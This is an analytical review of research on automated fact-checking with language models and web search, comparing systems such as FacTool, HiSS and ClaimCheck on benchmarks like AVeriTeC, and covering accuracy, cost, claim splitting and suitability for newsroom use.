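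ChatGPT also judged whole answers more accurately with search (64%) than without it (54%), although search had lowered its accuracy on single claims. More than half of the answers were flawed, which favored checkers that tended to reject answers. A program that rejected every answer would have scored 54%, the same as ChatGPT without search.

### Why tools helped so much more with citations

In the same paper, FacTool's gain over self-checking was much larger for citations. Chern and colleagues had ChatGPT answer research questions with references to the literature. Of the 186 citations it gave, 33 were correct and 153 were wrong. The better of GPT-4's two self-checks judged 44.75% of them correctly, compared with 98.39% for FacTool with GPT-4. The self-check accepted 96 wrong citations, while FacTool accepted none but rejected three correct ones. The gains for computer code and arithmetic,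 about 12 and 6 points, were between those for the previous test and for citations.

A chatbot that invents a reference gives it a plausible title and authors, so asking a similar model whether the reference is right mostly tests how plausible it sounds. Google Scholar supplies the information that the model lacks, and FacTool requires an exact match on title and year, which leaves little to interpret. On general knowledge, search had less to add because GPT-4 could already answer most of the questions, and the model also had to interpret a handful of snippets.

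News resembles both cases. A model has no information about last night's council vote, just as it has none about a paper that doesn't exist, so search could make a large difference. But a paper missing from Google Scholar probably doesn't exist, while a council vote that Google can't find may well have taken place, because no catalogue lists everything that happened yesterday. Even with a good catalogue to search, FacTool rejected a real paper on MDMA-assisted psychotherapy because the titles didn't match exactly.

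### Where the verdicts went wrong

Chern and colleagues found that ChatGPT did worse with search than without it mainly because its reasoning was faulty. The search had often returned the right evidence. For example, ChatGPT judged the claim "The modern-day version of fortune cookies was invented in the United ..." to be false, even though its own explanation said that a Japanese man named Makoto Hagiwara had created the cookies in San Francisco in 1914.

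GPT-4 made this kind of mistake too. For the claim "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn", one snippet gave Jupiter's density as 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre and Saturn's as 0.687, and another called Saturn the least dense planet in the solar system. GPT-4 cited both as support and labelled the claim true.

Other errors came from conflicting evidence. In the paper's example, the claim gave Jupiter's density as 1.33, and the snippets gave 1.326 and 1.33. GPT-4's explanation included rounding as a possible reason for the difference, but Chern and colleagues list the case among FacTool's failures. Since such a small difference can cause an error, news reports with different casualty figures presumably can too.

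Some claims have no clear answer, such as "Fortune cookies are enjoyed by people all over the world." FacTool found that manufacturers make about three billion cookies a year and that Americans eat most of them. It accepted the claim, but the human label was different. More evidence would not help much, because the disagreement is about what "all over the world" means.

Xie and colleagues later examined 45 claims, out of the 233 in this test, that their own system, FIRE, had got wrong. In 15 cases the evidence was missing, incomplete or inaccurate, in 8 the model reasoned badly, and in 6 it relied on something false that it had learned in training. The other 16 had more to do with the test than with the checker, so a perfect score on the test would be suspicious. Of these, 8 concerned matters on which people reasonably disagree, including the origin of fortune cookies, 7 were unclear or subjective,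 and one wasn't a claim at all.

### The evidence on recent news

Chern and colleagues write that FacTool with GPT-4 is "especially capable" of checking precise statistics and recent events, discoveries or news. This is the part of the paper most relevant to news, and it is based on a few examples. They give no separate accuracy figure for recent claims and don't say how many of the 233 were recent.

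The best example is the claim "Argentina has not won the World Cup since 1986." Argentina won in December 2022, after the period that most of GPT-4's training data covered, so the model could hardly have had this information without search. Some of the search snippets listed the 2022 victory, but one gave 1986 as Argentina's last win and another counted only two titles. GPT-4 relied on the newer pages and correctly labelled the claim false. News checkers constantly have to separate current evidence from outdated evidence, and GPT-4 did so here, but this was a single claim about one of the most widely reported events of the year.

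The other news example is a claim that *Everydays: The First 5000 Days* was the most valuable digital artwork sold as a non-fungible token (NFT), a kind of digital ownership certificate. The snippets included a list of record sales with a more expensive one on it.

The examples of precise statistics are less convincing. FacTool marked as false the claim that *Everydays* had sold for $69 million, because the exact price was $69.3 million, and the paper counts this as a success. One snippet came from a news report that gave the price as $69 million. Most editors would accept the rounded figure, and a checker that objected to every such figure would flag many accurate news stories.

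### Reruns by other teams

Several teams have since run FacTool on the same 233 claims, usually to compare it with their own systems. *OpenFactCheck* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common framework for testing such systems and gave each one ready-made claims, so that differences in how they split a text would not affect the scores. *Loki* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a tool to assist human checkers, did the same. Xie and colleagues ran FacTool as a comparison for FIRE. The following counts come from their published recall figures and may be off by one.

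| Tested by | Judging model | False claims caught (of 56) | True claims rejected (of 177) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chern and colleagues | ChatGPT | 43 | 47 | 74% |
| Chern and colleagues | GPT-4 | 45 | 26 | 84% |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 3 8B | 51 | 110 | 51% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47 | 73 | 65% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 43 | 55 | 71% |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 46 | 57 | 71% |
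| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4o | 37 | 34 | 77% |

None of the reruns reached the original 84% accuracy, and only one beat the 76% that comes from always answering "true". FacTool caught most of the false claims in every rerun, but the number of true claims it rejected ranged from 34 to 110. The 110 came from the rerun with LLaMA 3 8B, a small free model from Meta that rejected most of the claims it checked.

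The two GPT-4o results are far apart, even though both teams used the same claims and the same search service. The teams may have used different versions of the model, and Google's results change over time. A single accuracy figure for FacTool describes only one run with one model at one time. These teams also had a stake in the results, because they were presenting rival systems. One researcher, Yuxia Wang, is an author of all three papers.

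Xie and colleagues also ran FIRE with its search turned off, a more direct test of what search adds. FIRE on GPT-4o caught about 40 of the 56 false claims with search and about 30 without it. It rejected about 20 true claims in both cases. On two other collections of chatbot claims, FELM-WK and BingCheck, turning search off made almost no difference. Xie and colleagues suggest that those claims are mostly common knowledge, which the model can judge from memory. That fits the contrast between general knowledge and citations, since search is useful when the model doesn't already know the answer.

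### True and false claims scored separately

Wang and colleagues tested systems for *OpenFactCheck* on FacTool's claims, the world-knowledge part of FELM, and the claims from Factcheck-Bench, which have detailed human labels for each step. They scored true and false claims separately, which avoids the problem with the original F1. The table gives the F1 for false claims.

| System | Judging model | Evidence | Factcheck-Bench | FacTool's claims | FELM-WK |
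|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | LLaMA 3 8B | Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| FacTool | LLaMA 3 8B | Web | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| FactScore | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| FacTool | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Web | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Perplexity (a commercial search chatbot) | Its own | Web | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4 | Web | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Always "false" | None | None | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

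These are poor scores. On FELM-WK, FacTool with GPT-3.5 does no better than a program that calls everything false, and Perplexity does worse. Even the best result, 0.63 for Factcheck-GPT on Factcheck-Bench, combines a recall of 80% with a precision of only 52%, so nearly half of the claims it labels false are true. Most of the F1 scores for "true" are much higher, but a program that always answers "true" also does well on that measure.

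Part of the explanation is that false claims were the minority in all three collections, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than correct detections. Another part is that evidence against a false claim is harder to find. In Factcheck-Bench, Wang and colleagues' annotators could not settle 76 of the 159 false claims (48%) from the automatic search results, compared with 125 of the 472 true ones (26%). A true statement usually appears somewhere in roughly the same words, but people rarely write a page to deny an error that a chatbot has just invented. More than half of the evidence the automatic search returned was irrelevant.

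The F1 for "false" was four to thirteen points higher with evidence from the web than with evidence from Wikipedia, depending on the model and the collection. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source, because the Wikipedia results use FactScore's method and the web results use FacTool's, which has different prompts and searches differently. Web evidence could plausibly help, though, since Wikipedia covers only part of what people ask chatbots about.

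The effect of the judging model is less consistent. Replacing LLaMA 3 8B with the stronger GPT-3.5 in FacTool raised the share of true FELM-WK claims it accepted from 31% to 62%, but lowered the share of false ones it caught from 79% to 54%. The F1 for "false" hardly changed, so on this collection GPT-3.5 accepted more claims without being better at identifying the false ones. Factcheck-GPT, the only system in the table that used GPT-4, did better on all three collections, but it also had a different design and a more expensive search service, so the improvement can't be attributed to GPT-4 alone.

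Such error rates matter when people use a checker to grade chatbots. Chern and colleagues graded chatbots with FacTool, treating its verdicts as correct, and GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Vicuna. In *OpenFactCheck*, FacTool with GPT-3.5 graded answers by GPT-4 and two LLaMA 2 models and marked between 89% and 94% of their claims as true. Yet on FacTool's own 233 claims, it marked only about half as true, while human labels put the share at three-quarters. Differences in how the answers were split into claims may explain some of this gap, but its size still makes the grades hard to trust.

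### What a check costs

In *OpenFactCheck*, FacTool was cheaper and faster than Factcheck-GPT. FacTool checked 765 claims in half an hour for about $2.50 in search fees and $12.20 in GPT-3.5 fees, or just under two cents a claim. Factcheck-GPT took more than seven and a half hours and cost about $40, or five cents a claim. It used a search service that charged 15 times as much per query, and it used GPT-4, which was far more expensive than GPT-3.5.

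With newer models, FacTool's searches can now cost more than the model itself. When Xie and colleagues ran FacTool with GPT-4o-mini on 559 claims, the model cost $1.49 and the searches $3.67, or about one cent a claim in total. With GPT-4o, the model alone cost $24.76. At these rates, checking a news article with 30 checkable claims would cost roughly 30 cents with GPT-4o-mini and $1.50 with GPT-4o.

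The staff time spent on false alarms costs more than running the system. In the *OpenFactCheck* run with GPT-3.5, FacTool flagged about 120 of the 233 claims, and about 73 of those were true. The run cost less than five dollars, but if a person needs ten minutes to clear each false alarm, clearing them all would take about 12 hours. A system that costs five cents a claim and raises half as many false alarms would be better value for almost any newsroom.

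### From chatbot answers to news

All of these results come from claims that chatbots made, mostly about subjects such as history, geography and science. Chatbot errors are often wrong details in a text that is otherwise fine. When annotators corrected the false answers in Factcheck-Bench, they kept most of the original wording and nearly all of the meaning. A test that uses such errors and labels claims only "true" or "false" cannot show whether a checker would detect a politician's accurate but misleading statement.

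The mix of errors was also partly the researchers' choice. For Factcheck-Bench, Wang and colleagues collected mistakes that ChatGPT users had posted on Twitter, thought up more questions themselves, and added answers that had been automatically scored as mostly wrong. This is a sensible way to get enough false claims to study, but the share of errors in the benchmark is no guide to how many a newspaper contains.

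Most of the tests began with ready-made claims, so they also don't measure mistakes in splitting a text into claims. Chern and colleagues tested that step separately, on 100 summaries from the collection that supplied FacTool's sample report about Tomas Berdych. The claims that ChatGPT extracted shared most of their words with 527 claims written by people (an F1 of 0.78 for word overlap), and GPT-4 did about equally well. But word overlap is a weak measure for news, because dropping one word, such as "allegedly", can change what a claim means.

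*PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) includes a rare test of FacTool on claims that had circulated in public. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection drawn from fact-checking organisations, and Zhuang limited the evidence to pages published before each claim's verification date. FacTool with GPT-3.5 was right on 57.0% of the claims, below the 61.0% that always answering "false" would have scored.

That comparison is a little unfair to FacTool because about 15% of the claims were labelled "inconclusive", a label it cannot give. Its macro F1 on the other two labels was 58.2, compared with 37.9 for always answering "false", so it could tell true claims from false ones to some extent. SAFE, which bases each query on earlier results, reached 63.0% accuracy with the same model, and FIRE reached 69.2% with GPT-4o.

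## Experiments that vary one step or compare whole designs

A score for a whole system doesn't show which of its steps are useful. To find that out, researchers change one step and leave the others alone, for instance by checking the same text first whole and then in pieces.

### Splitting a text into claims

FacTool and many later systems begin by splitting the text into claims. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested whether this makes the verdicts more accurate. They compared checking texts whole with checking them after splitting by three methods, taken from the systems FactScore and VeriScore and from WiCE, a collection of Wikipedia claims. The models that judged the texts against search results included AlignScore and MiniCheck, which specialise in comparing a claim with a document, and GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model.

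The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported texts a system accepts and the share of unsupported texts it rejects. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Texts | Judging model | Whole | VeriScore's split | WiCE's split | FactScore's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
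| Chatbot answers (FELM) | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Chatbot answers (FELM) | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On Wikipedia claims, two of the three methods helped AlignScore slightly, but all three made MiniCheck three to nine points worse. FactScore's method made the most pieces, almost nine per chatbot answer, and did worst in three of the four rows.

Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A short claim is easier to judge than a long text, but each extra claim needs its own search and its own verdict, and either can go wrong. They write the gain from splitting as

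gain = A(split) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

where A is the judge's accuracy on texts of that complexity, e is the chance that a bad search result spoils the verdict on the whole text, and E is the combined chance that the splitting or one of its several searches does so. Suppose that e is 5% and E is 12%. A weak judge whose accuracy rises from 70% on whole texts to 85% on short claims gains about eight points overall. A strong judge that improves only from 90% to 93% loses about four. Hu and colleagues didn't measure e or E, so the formula accounts for the pattern in their results but can't predict the outcome for a new system.

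To test the effect of length, they joined between one and nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers into a text and had GPT-4o split it into a fixed number of pieces. For single sentences, F1 was 0.94 when they were judged whole and 0.85 when they were split into nine pieces. For nine-sentence texts, F1 rose from 0.62 whole to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of pieces was never larger than the number of sentences. A single quoted claim is therefore probably best left whole, while a full news report is long enough to benefit from some splitting.

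Splitting can also damage the content. One of the chatbot answers, about Russia's Su-57 fighter, ended with the factors its success would depend on. FactScore's method turned part of this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out what the factor affects. VeriScore's method dropped the sentence. Other splits repeated a fact in several pieces or changed its meaning. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for these errors and revise the split, FactScore's result on FELM rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. On political claims from PolitiFact, it rose only from 58.1% to 58.6%, which is not far above guessing.

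Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze point out in *DnDScore* that splitting and decontextualisation (putting the missing context back into each piece) work against each other, because splitting isolates a single fact and decontextualisation adds information to it.

Errors in splitting a text into pieces may matter less than they used to. For *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks answers about veterinary medicine, researchers inspected 120 machine-made splits and found faults in 11, most of them minor. Correcting the faulty splits changed those texts' scores by 0.07 on average. Even a good split can waste money, though. In *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the model of that name, splitting hardly changed GPT-4's results and made checking two to four times as slow and expensive.

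### Evidence for each part

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) reports the tests closest to breaking news. It uses 399 rumours that spread on Twitter during five news events, and news articles from within two days of each event. A model split the rumours into 1,169 parts. Human annotators gave each part a verdict and highlighted the passages that supported that verdict. Qwen3-14B, an open model, then judged whether each rumour was true or false, with different kinds of help.

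| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and its articles | 0.56 |
| The parts, with all the articles repeated for each | 0.58 |
| The parts, each with its own passages | 0.55 |
| The parts and their correct verdicts, with all the articles repeated | 0.59 |
| The parts and their correct verdicts, each with its own passages | 0.63 |
| The parts and a model's own verdicts, with all the articles repeated | 0.43 |
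| The parts and a model's own verdicts, each with its own passages | 0.60 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim helps when each part has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. The table supports this, but it also shows that the condition is hard to meet. The only clear improvement, to 0.63, required people to select the passages and supply the correct verdict on every part. With a model's own verdicts and unsorted articles, which is closer to what an automatic system would have, the score fell to 0.43. The last two rows come from a smaller test set and varied more from run to run. On MMM-Fact, a collection of fact-checked claims on many subjects, splitting without sorted evidence lowered macro F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

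FacTool falls between these cases. It searches separately for each claim, so each has its own evidence, but nobody checks that the search returned the right snippets.

Splitting a claim can help mainly because each part gets its own search. In *QuanTemp* (2024), which tested real claims about numbers and dates, splitting raised macro F1 by 8.84%, with the largest improvement on claims that were only partly correct. Searching for the original claim sometimes returned incomplete evidence or none, while questions about its separate aspects found more. If a complicated claim is left whole, a model may also accept all of it on evidence that supports only part, according to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026).

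### HiSS: splitting news claims and searching when unsure

*Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims* (Zhang and Gao, 2023) presents HiSS (hierarchical step-by-step prompting), in which GPT-3.5 splits a claim into parts and writes questions about each part, one at a time. After each question, the program asks the model whether it is confident it can answer. If so, the model answers from memory. Otherwise, the program sends the question to Google and gives the model the top snippet. The model chooses a verdict after the last question.

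One of their examples is the claim that Donald Trump "has said he loves war, 'including with nukes'". Trump had said in 2015 that he loved war "in a certain way", but his remark about nuclear weapons concerned whether Japan should have them. Human fact-checkers rated the claim half true. A version of GPT-3.5 that reasoned step by step, without splitting the claim into parts or searching for evidence, made up presidential speeches about loving war, ignored the nuclear part and answered "true".

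Zhang and Gao tested HiSS on 200 Snopes claims from RAWFC, which uses three verdicts, and 1,251 PolitiFact claims from LIAR, which uses all six PolitiFact ratings. They averaged precision and recall over the verdicts and calculated F1 from those averages.

| Method | Search | F1 on RAWFC | F1 on LIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | None | 48.5 | 27.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | None | 44.4 | 23.7 |
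| Step-by-step reasoning with search | The claim itself as the query | 49.2 | 25.4 |
| ReAct agent | The model writes the queries | 49.8 | 31.0 |
| HiSS | Only when unsure | 53.9 | 37.5 |

HiSS led on both collections, but its lead on LIAR looks larger than it was because most of it came from precision. Average recall, the share of each rating's claims that a method labelled correctly, was 31% for HiSS, 29% for ReAct and 25% for plain prompting.

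Removing the splitting step from HiSS lowered its F1 on RAWFC by 1.5 points, and removing the questions about each part lowered it by 2.9. On 200 claims, these differences amount to only a few verdicts. Without search, HiSS scored 49.8, barely above plain prompting, so splitting and questioning added little on their own.

Letting the model decide when to search barely reduced accuracy. HiSS generated 934 questions for the 200 claims and skipped the search for the 690, nearly three-quarters, whose answers the model rated as confident. Searching for every question would have raised F1 by one point, from 54.4 to 55.4. (HiSS scored 53.9 in the main results.) But the claims came from Snopes's archive, and much of the relevant information was probably in GPT-3.5's training data. As with FIRE, it may therefore not be possible to skip as many searches on fresh news without losing more accuracy.

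### Better queries or more searches

Zhang and Gao suspect that search helped step-by-step reasoning so little because the program used the claim itself as the query, which may return too little detail. ReAct, which writes its own queries, scored 5.6 points higher on LIAR, but it can also search repeatedly, so the wording of the queries may not be the whole reason. To improve the query, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *HerO at AVeriTeC*, first have a model write an imaginary fact-check of the claim and then look for documents that resemble it. Even if the imaginary fact-check is wrong, it is likely to use the same vocabulary as the real evidence.

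Recent models still have trouble with search queries. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), whose latest tests date from August 2026, compared four OpenAI and Anthropic models with built-in web search. It tested them on 783 questions about fixed facts from before May 2024 and 288 questions whose answers had changed after February 2025, such as who currently runs a company. The models could search up to twice. For the second set, Kale also gave the models evidence from a separate program that searched Google.

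| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, built-in search | Changed facts, built-in search | Changed facts, separate Google program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Search helped every model, even on facts old enough to be in its training data. On the changed facts, the models scored 19 to 25 points higher with the separate program than with their own search, so they could apparently use good evidence when they had it. Kale traces most of the failures to badly worded queries and poorly chosen sources. The questions were short and had answers of about two words, so a news claim with several parts would probably be harder to search for.

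The models were right least often when they searched twice. On the older facts, GPT-5-mini was right 94% of the time when it didn't search, 86% when it searched once and 65% when it searched twice. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 79%, 78% and 35%. The models presumably searched again mostly when a question was hard, so these figures don't show that searching made the answers worse. To measure what the second search adds, an experimenter would have to control the number of searches instead of leaving it to the model.

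### When to search at all

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used that kind of control in *To Call or Not to Call*. They ran every task three times: without the tool, with the model forced to use it, and with the choice left to the model. In one task, models described 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and another model scored the descriptions for factual accuracy from 0 to 1. The last column of the table shows the score from picking, with hindsight, the better of the first two runs for each subject. The percentages are the share of subjects for which the model searched.

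| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

For GPT-5.5, always searching raised the average by only 0.01, because losses on some descriptions nearly cancelled the gains on others. For GPT-OSS-120B, search improved 44% of the model's 350 weak or middling descriptions but worsened 32% of its 150 good ones. Search results can mislead a model that already had the right answer.

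The hindsight scores overstate what better decisions could achieve, because GPT-5.5's answers vary between runs and choosing the better of two runs would raise the score even if search had no effect. Still, the models clearly made poor decisions about when to search. Mistral never searched, although searching would have raised its score by 0.13, and GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after indicating that it needed no help.

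A model's internal activity can show whether it needs to search more reliably than its own statement does. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the numbers inside a model as it processes a question and predict whether the model needs help. When the classifier decided whether to search, Mistral searched for 73% of the subjects and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. A similar method in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. Both methods need access to the model's internal activity, which newsrooms that rent a commercial model don't have. For recent news, those newsrooms could use a cruder rule and search whenever a claim concerns something after the model's knowledge cutoff.

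### Judging mixed or misleading evidence

After the search, the model must work out what the evidence implies. To measure how much reasoning this takes, Putta and colleagues switched off ClaimCheck's written reasoning one step at a time on 100 claims.

| Where ClaimCheck reasons before answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| In every step | 75% |
| In every step except planning the search | 71% |
| In every step except combining the evidence | 72% |
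| In every step except summarising each page | 66% |
| In every step except choosing the verdict | 65% |
| In no step | 54% |

Reasoning mattered most for reading the pages and choosing the verdict. The drops of three and four points for the other two steps could be due to chance, because they amount to only three or four claims.

The wording of the prompt also affects the verdict. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) tried three versions of a verification prompt and found that accuracy varied by up to 6%. ClaimCheck's prompts suited Qwen3, and the system scored only 67% when Putta and colleagues ran it on OpenAI's o4-mini without adapting the prompts.

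Claims with evidence on both sides are the hardest to judge. One of the judging models in *QuanTemp* had an F1 of 0.80 on false claims, 0.51 on true ones and 0.39 on "conflicting" ones, even after the claims were split. That model is older and much smaller than today's chatbots, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Qwen3-14B labelled 24% of the parts of the breaking-news rumours false, although only about 9% were, and just 28% of those labels were correct. Akhter and colleagues compared it with a smaller network that labelled 35% of the parts "unverified". When each part had its own passages, the final verdicts were almost as good with the smaller network's labels (macro F1 0.58) as with Qwen's (0.60). The researchers conclude that abstaining does less damage to the final verdict than a confident mistake. But the smaller network identified only 4% of the false parts, compared with 31% for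 Qwen, so a newsroom would have little use for it.

Developers can also settle such cases in the prompt. ClaimCheck's prompt reserves the "conflicting" verdict for cases where reputable sources contradict each other and the contradiction can't be resolved. If no credible source supports a claim, the model is told to label it "refuted". That rule is often sensible for a viral rumour, but not for local news that no website has covered yet.

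### Passing doubtful claims to a person

If a model could reliably identify its doubtful verdicts, an editor could check only those. Yang compared Evidence Chain Evaluation, the agent that can answer "uncertain", with simpler uses of the same model, GPT-5.4. The test used 95 claims, of which 57 were true and 38 were false. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Right | Wrong | "Uncertain" |
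|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 92 | 3 | 0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 92 | 3 | 0 |
| Web search | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence Chain Evaluation | 87 | 2 | 6 |

The agent would have sent six claims to an editor and ordinary web search none, yet both made the same number of mistakes. Yang presents this as a trade-off between answering more claims and answering them more accurately, but on these figures the editor's extra work would not have reduced mistakes. Five of the six deferred claims rested on ordinary web pages and similar sources. This is weak evidence that the agent deferred the right claims, because most of the other claims rested on such sources too.

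With search, GPT-5.4 judged only one more claim correctly than with plain prompting, because it could already judge nearly all of them correctly without search. The test is therefore weak evidence about fresh news.

An editor could instead rank the claims by the model's stated confidence and check the lowest ones first. This works if most of the mistakes are among the least confident verdicts. Yang tested this with the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is smaller when the most confident verdicts contain fewer errors. Plain prompting had the best (lowest) score at 0.0048, followed by search (0.0082), step-by-step reasoning (0.0096) and Evidence Chain Evaluation (0.0182). The rule that counts every "uncertain" as an error worsens the last score. Each method made only two or three real mistakes, so one confident error can change the order, and an editor could not choose a sensible confidence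 cut-off from so few.

Other evidence on confidence is mixed. In HiSS, GPT-3.5's yes-or-no answers about its confidence were useful, since search added little when the answer was yes. But Kale found that newer models became overconfident once they had access to search. A confidence cut-off chosen for a model without search would then let too many mistakes through after search was turned on.

### AVeriTeC: scoring the evidence as well as the verdict

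Many of these systems have been tested on AVeriTeC, a collection of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Each claim has one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last covers claims that rely on selected facts, so AVeriTeC can represent misleading half-truths. Annotators justified each verdict with questions and answers based on web pages. The organisers supply a "knowledge store" of about 1,000 web pages per claim for systems that don't search the live web.

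In 2024 research teams ran their systems on the same AVeriTeC claims in a contest known as a shared task. Under the scoring rule described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), a system gets credit for a claim only if its verdict is correct and its evidence is close enough to what the human annotators collected. If it gives the right verdict on 75 claims out of 100 but has adequate evidence for only 60 of those 75, it scores 60%. A program that always answered "refuted" and offered no evidence would score zero. The rule can be unfair to a system that finds good evidence the annotators didn't use.

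Of the 21 entries in 2024, 18 beat the organisers' baseline. InFact won with 63%. It broke each claim into up to ten questions, answered them from the knowledge store and had GPT-4o choose a verdict from the answers. HerO, the system that searches with imaginary fact-checks, came second with 57%, although Yoon and colleagues used only openly available models. The AIC CTU entry from the Czech Technical University came third with 50%. It was a simple RAG system in which one module retrieved passages and a model then wrote the questions, answers and verdict in a single step.

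*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), which presents HerO's successor, HerO 2, reports stricter rules for that year. Entries could use only open models and had to check a claim in under a minute. The Czech team won this time, again with a simple RAG design, and HerO 2 came second. The winning score was only 33%, but this doesn't mean that systems had got worse, because the models had to be smaller and the organisers had changed how they compared evidence. The old method relied on similar wording, whereas the new one uses an LLM to break the evidence into separate facts.

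The two contests suggest that a many-step pipeline is worthwhile with a large model and plenty of time, and that a simple design can win with a small model and little time. This inference is tentative, because the entries also differed in their models, prompts and ways of retrieving pages.

### How ClaimCheck compares

Putta and colleagues compared ClaimCheck with these and other systems on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. They scored only whether the verdict was right, not the quality of the evidence. Papelo, another 2024 entry, writes and answers questions one at a time using web search.

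| System | Model | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papelo | GPT-4o mini | Web | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Same | None | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Same | None | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | Same | None | 53.2% |
| Always "refuted" | None | None | 61.0% |
| ClaimCheck (100 claims only) | o4-mini | Web | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | Same | Web, no date limit | 70.4% |
| DEFAME | GPT-4o | Web | 70.5% |
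| PASS-FC | GPT-4o | Web | 72.0% |
| InFact | GPT-4o | Knowledge store | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | Same | Web, no date limit | 74.6% |
| HerO | Llama 3.1 70B | Knowledge store | 75.2% |
| ClaimCheck (100 claims only) | Qwen3-32B | Web | 76.0% |
| ClaimCheck | Qwen3-4B | Web | 76.4% |

The row for always answering "refuted" is not in the original table. Its score is the share of development claims with that verdict, 61.0%, and all three models without evidence scored lower. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't support Putta and colleagues' interpretation of the models' scores as a sign that they know a good deal about which claims are true. The scores may be low partly because models without evidence chose "not enough evidence", an honest answer that is correct for only 7% of these claims.

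The two rows for Qwen3-4B give the best comparison for the effect of search. The model scored 52.0% without evidence and 76.4% inside ClaimCheck, which excluded pages published after the claim. The 52.0% figure comes from an earlier paper by the same group, so the prompts may have differed, but a 24-point gap is too large to be chance. GPT-4o gained 21 points from search, but some of that gain came from answer leakage.

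The differences at the top of the table are too small to rank the systems. ClaimCheck was right on 382 of 500 claims and HerO on 376, but a score of 76% on 500 claims has a margin of error of almost four points either way. For the rows with 100 claims, the margin is more than eight points. In those rows, ClaimCheck got 76 claims right with Qwen3-32B and 75 with Qwen3-4B, a difference too small to show that a larger model helps.

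The systems' ranking also changes when only verdicts count. HerO was ahead of InFact here, but InFact won the 2024 contest, where evidence also counted. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the contest used different claims, but InFact's evidence may have been closer to what the annotators had collected, which could explain the difference.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a system handles misleading claims. Only 7.6% of the development claims are labeled "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", and a system that never used that verdict or "not enough evidence" could still score up to 85.4%. Papelo's final version was instructed to avoid both, but the 41.5% in the table is for a version that could use all four verdicts. ClaimCheck's instructions also discourage the two rarer verdicts, which probably improves its accuracy on this test but makes it less useful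 for half-truths.

Even a system that read the evidence perfectly would lose points on some claims, because the human labels aren't consistent. AVeriTeC labels "Joe Biden wants to ban fracking" as refuted and "Joe Biden said he wants to ban fracking in the US" as conflicting, although both date from the same week in October 2020. The annotators chose the first label because Biden had never explicitly stated such an intention. For the second, they weighed a 2019 remark about eventually eliminating fossil fuels against his later denials. Putta and colleagues estimate that such ambiguities limit any system to about 80%.

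## Comparisons with and without search on claims journalists had already checked

The most direct way to measure what search adds is to give a model the same claims twice, once with search and once without. The archives of fact-checking organisations suit this test because they contain thousands of real public claims with professional verdicts. Most researchers use PolitiFact's archive, but its verdicts are freely available online, so a model may have seen them in training or may find them by searching.

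### How the answer gets into the test

Quelle and Bovet point out that a correct verdict without search may show only that the model remembers a fact-check from its training data. Comparing the model's accuracy on claims from before and after its knowledge cutoff partly tests this. If the model relies much on memorised fact-checks, it should be less accurate on the later claims.

A model with search can also find the journalists' fact-check online. *Althea* (2026) compared several chatbots and search tools on ten fact-checked claims. For a rumour about a property the Obamas had once rented, the output included Snopes's "False" rating and summary of the facts.

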